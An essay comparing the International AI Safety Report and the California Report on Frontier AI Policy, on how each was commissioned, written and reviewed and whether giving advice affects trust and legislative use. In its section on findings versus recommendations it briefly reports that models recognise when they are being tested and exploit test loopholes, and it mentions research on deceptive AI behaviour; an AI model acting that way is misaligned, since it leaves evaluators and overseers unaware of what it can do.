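# Expert reports on AI risk, with and without policy recommendations

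## Two kinds of expert report and how to compare them

Governments that are deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often ask a group of experts what the technology can do, what harm it could cause and how to prevent that harm. Some groups write a *policy-neutral report*, which sets out the evidence and, by mandate or by the group's own rule, makes no recommendations. Others write a *prescriptive report*, which also advises policymakers on what to do. The International AI Safety Report is a prominent example of the first kind, and the California Report on Frontier AI Policy is a prominent example of the second. The choice between them could affect how much readers trust the experts and how much lawmakers use the report.

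### The two reports

The International AI Safety Report is a series of assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to deliver it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The government announced at the outset that the report would "not make policy or regulatory recommendations". Bengio noted in the interim version, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), that it contained none, "as requested". The first full edition followed in January 2025.

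Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the rule in the second edition, published in February. They aim to help policymakers with what they call the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave society exposed.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was written for a single client, Governor Gavin Newsom. In September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, Newsom asked three senior figures from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to help the state develop an approach to generative AI, including suitable guardrails. The report, published on 17 June 2025, concentrates on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given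 time. It offers eight principles for officials to consider when they write new laws, including more transparency from AI companies and a system for people to report harm that AI has caused. But it "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation".

### From evidence to draft law

A report can give policy advice without backing a bill. Reports range from policy-neutral to prescriptive, with several positions in between. The table below illustrates this range using the rules that decide which AI developers a law covers. Lawmakers usually set a threshold, such as the amount of computation that a developer used to train a model ("training compute"). Every row except the last, which is a made-up example, comes from Bommasani and colleagues' discussion of thresholds.

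| Point on the scale | What the experts do | Example: thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Report what researchers know and where they disagree | Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but it is a weak guide to risk because it ignores how people use the model |
| Options with consequences | Lay out possible measures and what would follow from each | A law can sort developers by company size, by the cost of a model, by its test results or by its number of users. User numbers exist only after release, too late for duties about training data |
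| Conditional recommendation | Name the measure that serves a goal, and leave the goal to the policymaker | If the goal is to encourage start-ups, exempt small businesses. If it is to discourage misuse of dangerous capabilities, go by test results for those capabilities |
| Principles | State what any good law on the subject should respect | Thresholds should fit the goals of the law, and officials should be able to revise them |
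| Specific measures | Recommend or reject a particular rule | Do not use training compute alone |
| Draft legal text | Write the clause | A clause that puts duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations |

The table is ordered roughly by how much of the question the experts settle themselves, with later entries settling more. A general principle, such as balancing benefits against material risks, constrains a legislator less than a specific conditional recommendation does. It still comes later in the table because it contains a judgment about what the law should achieve, which a conditional recommendation leaves open.

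The California report belongs in the middle of the table, at principles, though parts of it fall on either side. It gets as far as specific measures when it favours a reporting system that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, but it drafts no legal text. The International AI Safety Report belongs near the top of the table, but not quite in the first row. Its second edition has a long chapter on risk management, covering company practices, technical safeguards and ways to make society more resilient, and the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the evaluation of methods for reducing risk among the first edition's tasks. A report that describes how well safeguards work has begun to lay out options. Both reports are therefore moderate examples of their kinds, and comparing them cannot show what a bare list of findings or a ready-made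 bill would have achieved.

### Four roles for scientists

The scale describes documents, and the political scientist Roger Pielke has a widely used vocabulary for the people who write them. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argued that scientists choose whether and how to engage in politics, and do so in one of four idealised roles. The *pure scientist* does research and keeps out of policy. The *science arbiter* answers a decision-maker's factual questions, as many expert advisory committees do. The *issue advocate* tries to narrow the choice, often to a single preferred outcome. The *honest broker of policy alternatives* tries to clarify the available options or add new ones, and leaves the choice to others. In a later newsletter series under the same title, Pielke compared the honest broker to a travel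 website that shows customers possible destinations without recommending one. He considers advocacy a legitimate part of democracy and doubts that anyone past the first year of graduate school is a pure scientist.

Honest brokers and science arbiters are easy to confuse because neither recommends anything. Experts barred from making recommendations could act as science arbiters by describing risks without mentioning remedies, but a legislator would probably find them much more useful as honest brokers, setting out every serious remedy with its costs and likely effects. Bengio and colleagues act mostly as arbiters and move towards brokering in their chapter on risk management. Bommasani and colleagues are brokers when they compare four ways to set a threshold, and mild advocates when they press for transparency and whistleblower protection.

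Banning recommendations does not guarantee that experts act as honest brokers, either. Pielke warns of a fifth figure, the *stealth issue advocate*, who presents advocacy as plain science. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, he accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of doing this. Other scholars doubt that anyone can be an honest broker. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay for the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), discusses the political theorist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency. Lindblom's alternative is a "thoughtful partisan", who recognises this and tries to help solve a shared problem without narrowing the public's choice. If Lindblom is right, no report is completely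 neutral, and experts differ mainly in how openly they show their commitments.

### Trust by whom

Whether policy-neutral reports earn more trust is too vague a question to answer as it stands. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied why decision-makers use some scientific information and ignore the rest. They drew on cases from water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, and their working paper led to a better-known article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They found that information needs three attributes to influence action:

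- *Credibility*: the audience believes that the information meets scientific standards.
- *Salience*: the information bears on a decision that the audience faces, and arrives in time for it.
- *Legitimacy*: the audience regards the process behind the information as unbiased and fair, with proper attention to its own values and concerns.

An assessment can fail if it falls seriously short on any one of them. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions of little interest to the governments it was written for, and those governments largely ignored its answers. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries questioned the process because it included so few scientists from those countries.

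All three attributes are judgments that an audience makes, and different audiences, such as members of the US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe, will judge the same study differently. Anyone who claims that one design earns "broader" trust therefore has to say who trusts it, whether governments, AI companies, other scientists, legislators or the public. Broad trust is also different from strong support, because a report can be very popular with one camp and rejected by another.

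Cash and colleagues also found that the attributes can conflict. Experts who work closely with decision-makers ask more relevant questions, but outsiders may suspect that politics influenced the answers. Keeping a distance protects experts' credibility but risks making their work irrelevant. For AI reports, this suggests that banning recommendations increases credibility, and perhaps legitimacy, but somewhat reduces salience, while giving advice does the reverse. The prediction is sensible, but it is based on studies of water and fish, where efforts to strengthen one attribute sometimes strengthened another. Readers who cannot check the science also judge it by who took part and which organisations supported it, so having a Turing Award winner as chair may do more for a report's credibility than any rule about recommendations.

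### What counts as moving legislation

Comparing reports' influence on law requires the same care, because research can be used in different ways. The sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven meanings of research "use" in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later scholars reworked her list, and three kinds of use now dominate the literature, according to *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, a study protocol from the field that measures research use. *Instrumental use* is using research to decide on or draft a specific measure, as when a legislator adds whistleblower protection to a bill because an expert report recommended it. *Conceptual use* changes how people understand or describe a problem, without supplying a measure. For example, a minister who starts to think of AI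 policy in terms of the evidence dilemma is using the International AI Safety Report conceptually. *Symbolic use* is citing research to justify a position already held.

Weiss thought instrumental use was rare. She called the hope that commissioned studies would settle decisions "wildly optimistic", because that requires a well-defined decision, clear findings that reach the right people before they make up their minds, and no strong political interest on the other side. Studies that did have a direct effect mostly influenced minor, narrow decisions. Far more often, she thought, ideas from research gradually shape how officials and the public think.

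The three kinds of use are hard to tell apart in practice. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) warns that the boundaries blur and that policymakers themselves probably cannot say exactly how they used a piece of research. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for measuring the influence of research on policy, points out that symbolic use is especially hard to identify because politicians may not admit to it or even notice it. Symbolic use still has some value. The National Research Council observes that when one side argues from evidence, the other finds that evidence harder to ignore.

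These difficulties bias the comparison towards prescriptive reports. It is easy to count how many of a report's recommendations appear in a statute. A policy-neutral report makes no recommendations, so it scores zero on this measure however much it changed legislators' minds. A fairer test is whether lawmakers would have written a different law, or none, without the report, but that is much harder to establish for either kind.

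### An awkward pair to compare

The largest obstacle to comparing the two reports is that they were written in different circumstances. Bengio and his colleagues write for dozens of governments, from Chile to China, that share no legislature. Bommasani and colleagues wrote for California, a single state that can pass its own law and is home to many of the leading AI companies. Its governor had just rejected one bill, and its legislators had yet to pass the next, SB 53. If the California report influenced legislation more, its timing and readership could explain that as well as its recommendations could.

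The clients also influenced the designs. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree to collect evidence, which is plausibly why the Bletchley countries wanted a report without advice. The same disagreement would make joint legislation unlikely whatever the experts wrote. Newsom, by contrast, asked for help with guardrails. Anyone who simply compares outcomes would credit or blame the design for conditions that predate the reports.

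The two reports are also linked. Bommasani and colleagues draw directly on the international assessment for their account of AI's capabilities and risks, and they use the evidence dilemma to argue for measures that would generate more evidence, such as disclosure by companies and access for outside researchers. Bengio reviewed their draft. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the California report, then joined the writing group for the second international edition. The international assessment therefore deserves some of the credit for any law that follows the California report, even though it made no recommendations itself.

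Ideally, researchers would compare the two kinds of report by giving the same client, at the same time, two reports that differed only in whether they gave advice. They can approximate this when studying trust by randomly assigning readers to see an expert's statement with or without a recommendation. Reports can't be randomly assigned to legislatures, so evidence about the effect on lawmaking has to come from tracing how particular provisions entered bills and from the record of other advisory bodies.

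## How the two reports were commissioned, written and reviewed

The table compares how the California report and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report were produced. The processes were very different, and many of the differences result from who commissioned each report.

| Stage | International AI Safety Report (2026) | California report (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The UK government, with the support of the countries at Bletchley | Governor Gavin Newsom |
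| Task | Summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them | Help the state develop an approach to generative AI, including guardrails |
| Advice | No specific policy recommendations | Eight principles for officials to consider |
| Authors | A team of over 30, from many institutions and several countries | 23 people from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment |
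| Reviewers | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | 24 named experts, then anyone who filled in a public form |
| Final say | The chair, Yoshua Bengio | Not spelled out, though Newsom gave the task to three co-leads |
| Disclaimer | The text may not represent the views of the chair, the contributors or the governments | The text does not represent the positions of the authors' institutions |

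### Clients and mandates

The countries at Bletchley agreed that the report should be "international, independent and inclusive", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Britain has handled much of the administration since then, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. The UK government (2025) described its role as temporary, lasting until the report had a long-term international home, but the same two organisations still ran the secretariat for the 2026 edition.

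The report is timed to the AI summits that began at Bletchley. The interim version was ready for Seoul in May 2024, the first full edition for Paris in February 2025 and the second for India in 2026. Each time, a British minister and a minister from the host country wrote a foreword. Governments launch the report but do not write it. In the interim version, Bengio said it was important to him that Britain had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

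Newsom's request was simpler because it involved one politician and three people: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. Generative AI is a very broad subject, and Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on frontier models, leaving out AI's effects on work, the environmental impact of data centres and many specific kinds of misuse.

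These mandates called for different kinds of answer. Bengio's team can describe capabilities, risks and safeguards by summarising research. Advising Newsom on what approach California should take required more than that, because the answer also depends on what the state wants and is able to do.

### How the neutral rule changed

Each edition of the international report has its own version of the rule against recommendations:

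- **May 2024.** Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim version, wrote that it "does not comment on what policy options are appropriate responses" to the risks.
- **January 2025.** Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that the first full edition "does not recommend specific policies" and should be highly relevant to policy "but not in any way prescriptive".
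- **February 2026.** Bengio and colleagues wrote that the second edition makes no "specific policy recommendations".

Read literally, the 2026 rule is looser. It excludes only *specific* recommendations, while the earlier promise not to comment on suitable policies also excluded general advice such as "governments should demand more transparency". The change may only reflect an editor's preference for a shorter sentence, and readers would have to check the text itself to see whether the writers stay neutral in practice. The reason for the rule was clear from the start, because Bengio said in both earlier versions that policymakers have to choose how to balance opportunities against risks, and how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. Scientific evidence can only inform those choices.

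The reports have also come to cover a wider range of remedies. The 2024 report described technical methods for reducing risk and explicitly left out policy interventions. The corresponding chapter in 2025 was still called "Technical approaches to risk management". In 2026 it was called "Risk management" and included a section on building societal resilience.

The 2026 edition covers a narrower range of risks than the 2025 edition, which discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four to concentrate on *emerging risks*, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explained that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, and that other bodies, including the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), can cover the broader effects. The narrower scope makes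 neutrality harder to maintain, because a summary of a disputed subject depends more on its writers' judgment. Researchers have documented biased outputs and privacy violations well, but they still disagree about whether people could lose control of AI systems.

Late in 2025 the team also began to publish shorter reports, called Key Updates, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. The first full edition, for example, had an evidence cutoff of 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were far better than any previous model's on several difficult tests, and Bengio added a note at the front telling readers to bear this in mind. The UK government published the first Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, in October 2025, and a second, on technical safeguards and risk management, in November.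 The October update carries the same statement that the report endorses no particular policy.

### Authors and final say

The number of experts who contributed to the international report rose from 75 in 2024 to 96 in 2025 and over 100 in 2026. These totals include senior advisers, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, and most of the people counted did not write the report. The writing team for 2026 had just over 30 members, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl under Bengio.

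Governments choose the advisory panel. The UK government announced the panel's first 32 members in 2024, with nominees from the European Union, the United Nations and the countries it had invited to Bletchley. They included academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Angela McLean, Britain's chief scientific adviser.

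Official descriptions of the panel's role have become more modest. The UK government said on its page for the interim report that the panel had overseen the work, and Bengio thanked its members for helping to shape the scope. By October 2025 the standard wording was that the panel "provided technical feedback only". It is hard to know how much the members' work changed. The newer wording lets governments nominate someone without seeming to approve the conclusions, and lets the writers accept government nominees without seeming to take instructions.

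Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, yet according to the disclaimer it may not represent even his views. The disclaimers in 2024 and 2025 said that it did not. The report is a synthesis of other people's research, and a chair can be responsible for an accurate summary of a debate without agreeing with every side. The disclaimer does mean, however, that no named person or government endorses the text as a statement of opinion.

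The California report has a narrower disclaimer. Its authors wrote as independent scholars, and the report does not represent their institutions' positions, but they did not distance themselves from its content. When Bommasani and colleagues "caution against" a certain kind of threshold, critics of that advice know whom to argue with, because all 23 authors are named on the cover page. However, all 23 came from three American institutions. That suited a governor who wanted advice on state policy, but a similar team could hardly have claimed to speak for scientists worldwide.

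### Standards of evidence

Both teams had to decide what counts as good evidence in a field where much of the research has not been peer reviewed. For the international report, Bengio listed several signs of a high-quality source: an original contribution, engagement with earlier research, good-faith discussion of objections, an explanation of the methods and their limits, and influence among scientists. The interim version's reference list has an asterisk beside any source published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors working at one, so readers can see how far a claim about AI risk depends on those companies.

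Bommasani and colleagues were more concerned with kinds of evidence than with the quality of individual sources. They pointed out that evidence-based policy in medicine often relies on randomised trials, but the science of AI is too immature for that. They therefore accepted any systematic analysis that accounts for the science and its context, including simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and comparisons with the history of other technologies. They argued for looking beyond harm that has already happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict extensive damage.

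The international team also used evidence beyond observed harm. For the 2026 edition it drew on laboratory studies, modelling, theoretical analysis, forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The more important difference between the reports is what their evidence is about. Research on AI systems can show that a risk is serious, but advice on regulation also needs evidence about regulation. There was very little of that for frontier AI in 2025, so Bommasani and colleagues looked for it in the history of other industries.

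### Review

Bengio wrote in the interim report that the team had intentionally excluded input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the advisory panel, Hiroaki Kitano, worked for Sony. Because companies do much of the research on AI safety, Bengio invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among the reviewers in 2025, and OpenAI joined in 2026. Civil society reviewers have included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND.

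The 2026 edition went through two stages of review. Outside specialists first commented on early drafts. The writers then combined the drafts and sent the result to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers and the chair considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", so no reviewer had a veto.

In 2024, Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus in the panel, and members who still disagreed could have their views printed at the back of the report. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for future editions of the policy-neutral report to cover the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce risks to society, and to discuss the role of human rights assessments. The contents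 pages of the two full editions list no section for differing views. Panel members may have had no disagreements left by then, but readers cannot check this.

In California, the experts who reviewed the draft of 18 March 2025 included the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the former US homeland security secretary Janet Napolitano and Bengio. The list of 24 reviewers gives no AI company as an affiliation. The working group also posted the draft online with a feedback form, and companies and the rest of the public had until 8 April to respond. It received over 60 submissions, with at least 25% each from academia, industry and civil society. People with strong opinions or a professional interest were probably the most likely to reply. The working group promised not to publish individual responses and printed a summary instead.

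The summary is unusually frank about criticism. Many respondents were unsure what the report was for, understandably, since it offers principles for legislation but takes no position on any bill. Some thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, because AI developers voluntarily publish safety reports and frameworks. Others wanted precise definitions of terms such as "adverse event". Some argued that computing thresholds are useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. A few doubted that California's government had the expertise to oversee AI. The working group said it disagreed with many of these criticisms but considered them worth further public discussion.

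Bommasani and colleagues did change the text, as they explain at the end of the final version. They:

- added new evidence of risk, including signs that models were getting closer to helping novices make biological weapons;
- said more about how state rules relate to federal ones;
- discussed the possibility that compulsory disclosure could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech;
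- considered whistleblower protection for people who are not employees, such as contractors;
- strengthened their argument for starting with a narrow definition of adverse events, so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones;
- strengthened their criticism of thresholds that depend only on training compute.

They attributed the changes to review, feedback and the pace of the field together, so the effect of the submissions alone cannot be determined, but several changes match criticisms in the summary. Some, such as the discussion of free speech, deal with problems a legislator would face when drafting a law. A team making no recommendations would have had much less reason to work on these problems.

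### From historical cases to eight principles

The California report's main historical argument uses three cases. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when different rules could plausibly have changed the outcome, considered what people knew at the time, and drew lessons for AI.

The internet began as a network for a small, trusted community, and its designers paid little attention to security. Researchers pointed out weaknesses as early as the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who wanted to count the machines on the internet, released a program that copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix once businesses and the public depended on the network. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that early design choices last and become harder to correct over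 time.

Tobacco companies confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed uncertainty and paid for studies that would prolong the debate. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs, and weak federal rules also blocked stronger action by the states. Much of the companies' evidence came out through lawsuits, which led in 1998 to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years. The authors argued that earlier disclosure could have spared the public some of the harm and the companies some of the expense. They added that disclosure alone would not have been enough, because companies can distort evidence that is already public, so someone independent has to check their claims.

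Energy companies had good climate forecasts decades ago. In 1968, scientists working for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide concentrations could rise by 25% by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming quite accurately, while the company called such projections speculative. This case also supports independent assessment, and it shows that a simulation can correctly predict a danger long before anyone observes the damage.

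Shorter examples show regulation working well. Pesticide rules combine fines with financial support for farmers, builders still put up houses under very detailed codes, and seat belts save thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful. In 1984, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them.

From these cases, and from research on AI companies and on regulation in other fields, the authors arrived at eight principles:

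1. Policies should balance the benefits of AI against its material risks.
2. Policymakers should use many kinds of evidence, including simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm.
3. Early design choices deserve special care because they shape what is possible later.
4. Policymakers should create an environment in which reliable evidence comes to light, in a way that protects consumers, uses the industry's expertise and recognises companies with good safety practices.
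5. Greater transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust.
6. Whistleblower protection, evaluations by third parties and public disclosure are key tools for achieving transparency.
7. Governments can use adverse event reporting to monitor harm after release and to update existing regulation.
8. Thresholds should fit the purpose of the policy that uses them.

The historical cases mostly support the second, third and fourth principles and the general argument for openness. The fifth also has more direct evidence. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored major AI developers on how much they disclose. They averaged 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for their models' effects on society.

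The cases are suggestive but selective evidence for policy. In the three long ones, governments did too little or acted too late, and in the three short ones they regulated successfully. None is about a government that hastily adopted rules that proved useless or stifled a valuable technology, which is the other danger in the evidence dilemma. Some respondents to the draft complained that it neglected policy failures and proposed further cases. Bommasani and colleagues qualified the parallels, saying that they did not mean to equate the motives of AI companies with those of tobacco companies, and that AI crosses borders in a way that buildings and seat belts do not. The history gives good reasons to want outside scrutiny of companies that know more than the public does, but much less guidance on how strict that scrutiny should be.

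### An example: adverse event reporting

The seventh principle shows most clearly how the authors moved from evidence to advice. An *adverse event* is a harm or other unwanted outcome that comes to light once a product is in use. Developers cannot predict every adverse event through testing, and regulators usually know less than developers, so other industries have set up reporting systems. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the US aviation regulator. American health agencies collect reports of problems after vaccination. The OECD had a monitor for AI, but it relied mostly on news stories.

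Bommasani and colleagues expected four benefits from a good system. Regulators would discover harms that nobody had thought to look for, companies would fix problems before they became expensive, government and industry would coordinate better, and the cost would be fairly low because companies would report only when something went wrong. They built this argument on a 2023 recommendation by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body. They disclose in a footnote that some of them also wrote that recommendation, so it is not fully independent support for their argument.

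They then described three difficulties. A definition of reportable events has to be broad enough to catch surprises without flooding regulators with trivial reports. Someone has to read and investigate the reports, which is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years for mandatory cyber incident reports in the United States. Experience in medicine suggests that people fail to report even when the law requires it.

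Their advice responds to most of these problems:

- Start with a short list of clearly defined harms, and expand it as reports come in.
- Make reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.
- Pass the reports to agencies that already have expertise and legal powers in the relevant area.
- Use those existing powers where possible instead of waiting for new laws about AI.

The first item is the best supported, because systems in other fields have suffered from criteria that were too inclusive. The case for the system as a whole depends more on judgment. Bommasani and colleagues listed low cost among its benefits, then cited a multi-billion-dollar estimate for a comparable system. They argued that the benefits of that system probably far exceed its cost because cyber incidents are so expensive, but estimates of that expense vary widely. They also could not show that reporting reduces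 harm from AI, since nobody had run such a system for long enough. Their recommendation was still reasonable, as the approach has worked elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also discuss incident reporting in their 2026 edition, as a risk management practice that can provide more evidence, while Bommasani and colleagues told California how to design it.

### The people who worked on both reports

Several experts worked on both reports, which suggests that the reports were not written by separate camps, one that likes giving advice and one that is more cautious. Four of the 23 California authors had contributed to the first full edition of the international report, which came out five months earlier. Rishi Bommasani and Inioluwa Deborah Raji were among its writers, and Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers. Bommasani had also worked on the interim version. Cuéllar and another member of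 the California team, Elena Cryst, informally reviewed the 2026 edition.

Seven of the California report's 24 reviewers also worked on the 2026 international edition or reviewed it. Bengio chaired it, Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, Jessica Newman was one of the writers, and Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage, David Evan Harris and Helen Toner commented on it informally.

Bommasani and Scott Singer led the writing of a report full of policy advice in June 2025 and helped write one without specific recommendations eight months later. Their opinions about AI policy probably changed very little in that time, but their instructions were completely different. Only a minority of each team worked on both reports, and California's team included more specialists in American law and policy. Even so, the reports differ more in design than in the experts who wrote them. Readers who trust the international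 report because its writers seem to have no policy views are wrong about at least some of those writers.

The overlap also makes agreement between the reports weaker confirmation of a danger than agreement between two unconnected teams would be. Some of the California authors had helped write the edition they relied on for their account of AI's risks.

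## Where a finding ends and a recommendation begins

Both AI reports discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". Models now often recognise that they are being tested, or exploit loopholes in the test, so a developer could release a model without knowing what it can do. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that risk assessment by third parties is "essential for building a more complete evidence base". Both quotations are phrased as statements of fact, but the first reads as a finding and the second as advice.

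### One subject in four wordings

The examples below are invented, though most of their content comes from the two reports. Each one after the first needs an assumption about values that the one above it does not need.

| Wording | Example | Added assumption about values |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Some models can tell a test from real use, so developers' tests may miss dangerous capabilities | Missed dangers matter enough to report |
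| Option with consequences | A state could make developers let outsiders test a model before release. Outsiders have less financial interest in a good result and may notice what the developer overlooked. Releases would take longer, and a model that recognises tests could fool outsiders too | This option deserves a legislator's time, and these are the consequences that count |
| Conditional recommendation | If the state's priority is to discover dangerous capabilities before release, it should require outside testing | Anyone with that priority would accept the side effects |
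| Recommendation | The state should require outside testing before release | Discovering dangers early is worth the delay and expense |

The last two rows also rest on a factual assumption that outside testing would find more dangers than the alternatives, such as better tests by the developers themselves. Arguments about neutrality usually focus on values, but the factual assumption is often the weaker part of a recommendation.

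Bommasani and colleagues' sentence is closest to the third row. Outside assessment is essential *if* you want a more complete evidence base, and hardly anyone would object to that goal, so the condition goes unstated. The paper's three reasons are that thousands of people are willing to test models, that those people are more varied than a developer's staff, and that they have no commercial ties to the company. These are good reasons to think outsiders would add something, but they don't establish that a state should make outside testing compulsory. The specific advice from Bommasani and colleagues was milder than the fourth row. Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so researchers who test a model risk a ban or a lawsuit, and the paper favoured a *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection for people who do such research in the public interest.

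The finding in the first row also moves readers toward a recommendation. Almost everyone wants developers to know what they are releasing, so many readers will supply the missing assumptions and arrive at the fourth row by themselves. Leaving the last step to readers respects their right to choose, but on some subjects they have to add very little to reach a recommendation.

### Choices that neutral writers still make

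Even if a report tried to stay in the first row, its writers would have to decide which risks to cover, which evidence to accept, which safeguards to describe and how to introduce the problem.

The 2026 edition's focus on emerging risks shows how much depends on the first decision. The declaration countries signed at Bletchley mentioned both dangers at the frontier of AI and effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it could have justified either emphasis. Focusing on the frontier is sensible, but it is a judgment about which problems most need attention, and the evidence alone does not determine the report's scope. According to Bommasani and colleagues' summary, the 2025 edition grouped scams, fake intimate images, bias and privacy violations together as harms with established evidence. When the scope changed, the 2026 edition kept only the first two. The 2026 edition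 is no less accurate as a result, but a legislator worried about biased hiring software will get little help from it.

The standard of evidence also affects how large the risks appear. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a position paper addressed to a leading AI conference, Bommasani (2025) pointed out that public health bodies generally grade studies on a standard scale before using them for policy, while the international report relies on its authors' judgment. A stricter rule, such as compulsory peer review, would have kept out some errors, but probably also much of the recent research on deceptive behaviour by AI models, and the risks would have looked smaller. Bommasani considers the international report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but not a scientific consensus, which he thinks no institution is yet equipped to form. Readers could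 easily mistake a calm, neutral summary for such a consensus.

A description of safeguards can read as a shortlist. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that it highlights "practical approaches", and named model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take a certain precaution if a model becomes capable enough to need it. Leading developers already use all three to manage risk, and 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Even if its writers don't favour industry, a survey of remedies that follows the evidence will tend to favour what companies already do, because nobody can study the results of an untried measure.

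The evidence dilemma, which introduces the whole subject, is less balanced than it looks. It names one danger in acting early and another in waiting, but Bengio and colleagues describe evidence about AI's risks as "slow to emerge", which suggests that the risks are there and the evidence is late. A sceptic would say that evidence may be scarce because some of the risks are small. The dilemma also leaves out the possibility of a rule that works as intended but whose lost benefits outweigh the harm it prevents, which is what many opponents of AI regulation fear most. In the 2025 wording, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while the 2026 summary mentions only the danger of entrenching ineffective ones.

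Someone who worries about entrenching bad rules can accept the dilemma in full and still decide to wait, so it isn't a disguised recommendation. But starting from the dilemma favours measures that produce more evidence, like those in the California report, because nobody has to settle the larger question first. A legislator who began by asking whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms might not have started with those measures.

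### Inductive risk

The choices so far concern what to include. But according to a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, the *argument from inductive risk*, scientists make value judgments even when they decide whether a single claim is true. Inductive risk is the chance of error when someone draws a conclusion from incomplete evidence.

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version:

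1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake, which is an ethical question.

Rudner compared two factory inspections. We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence. Statistical tests also require a decision about how much evidence is enough. With the common 5% significance level, a test of a useless drug will wrongly find an effect one time in 20, and no mathematical rule makes 5% the correct figure.

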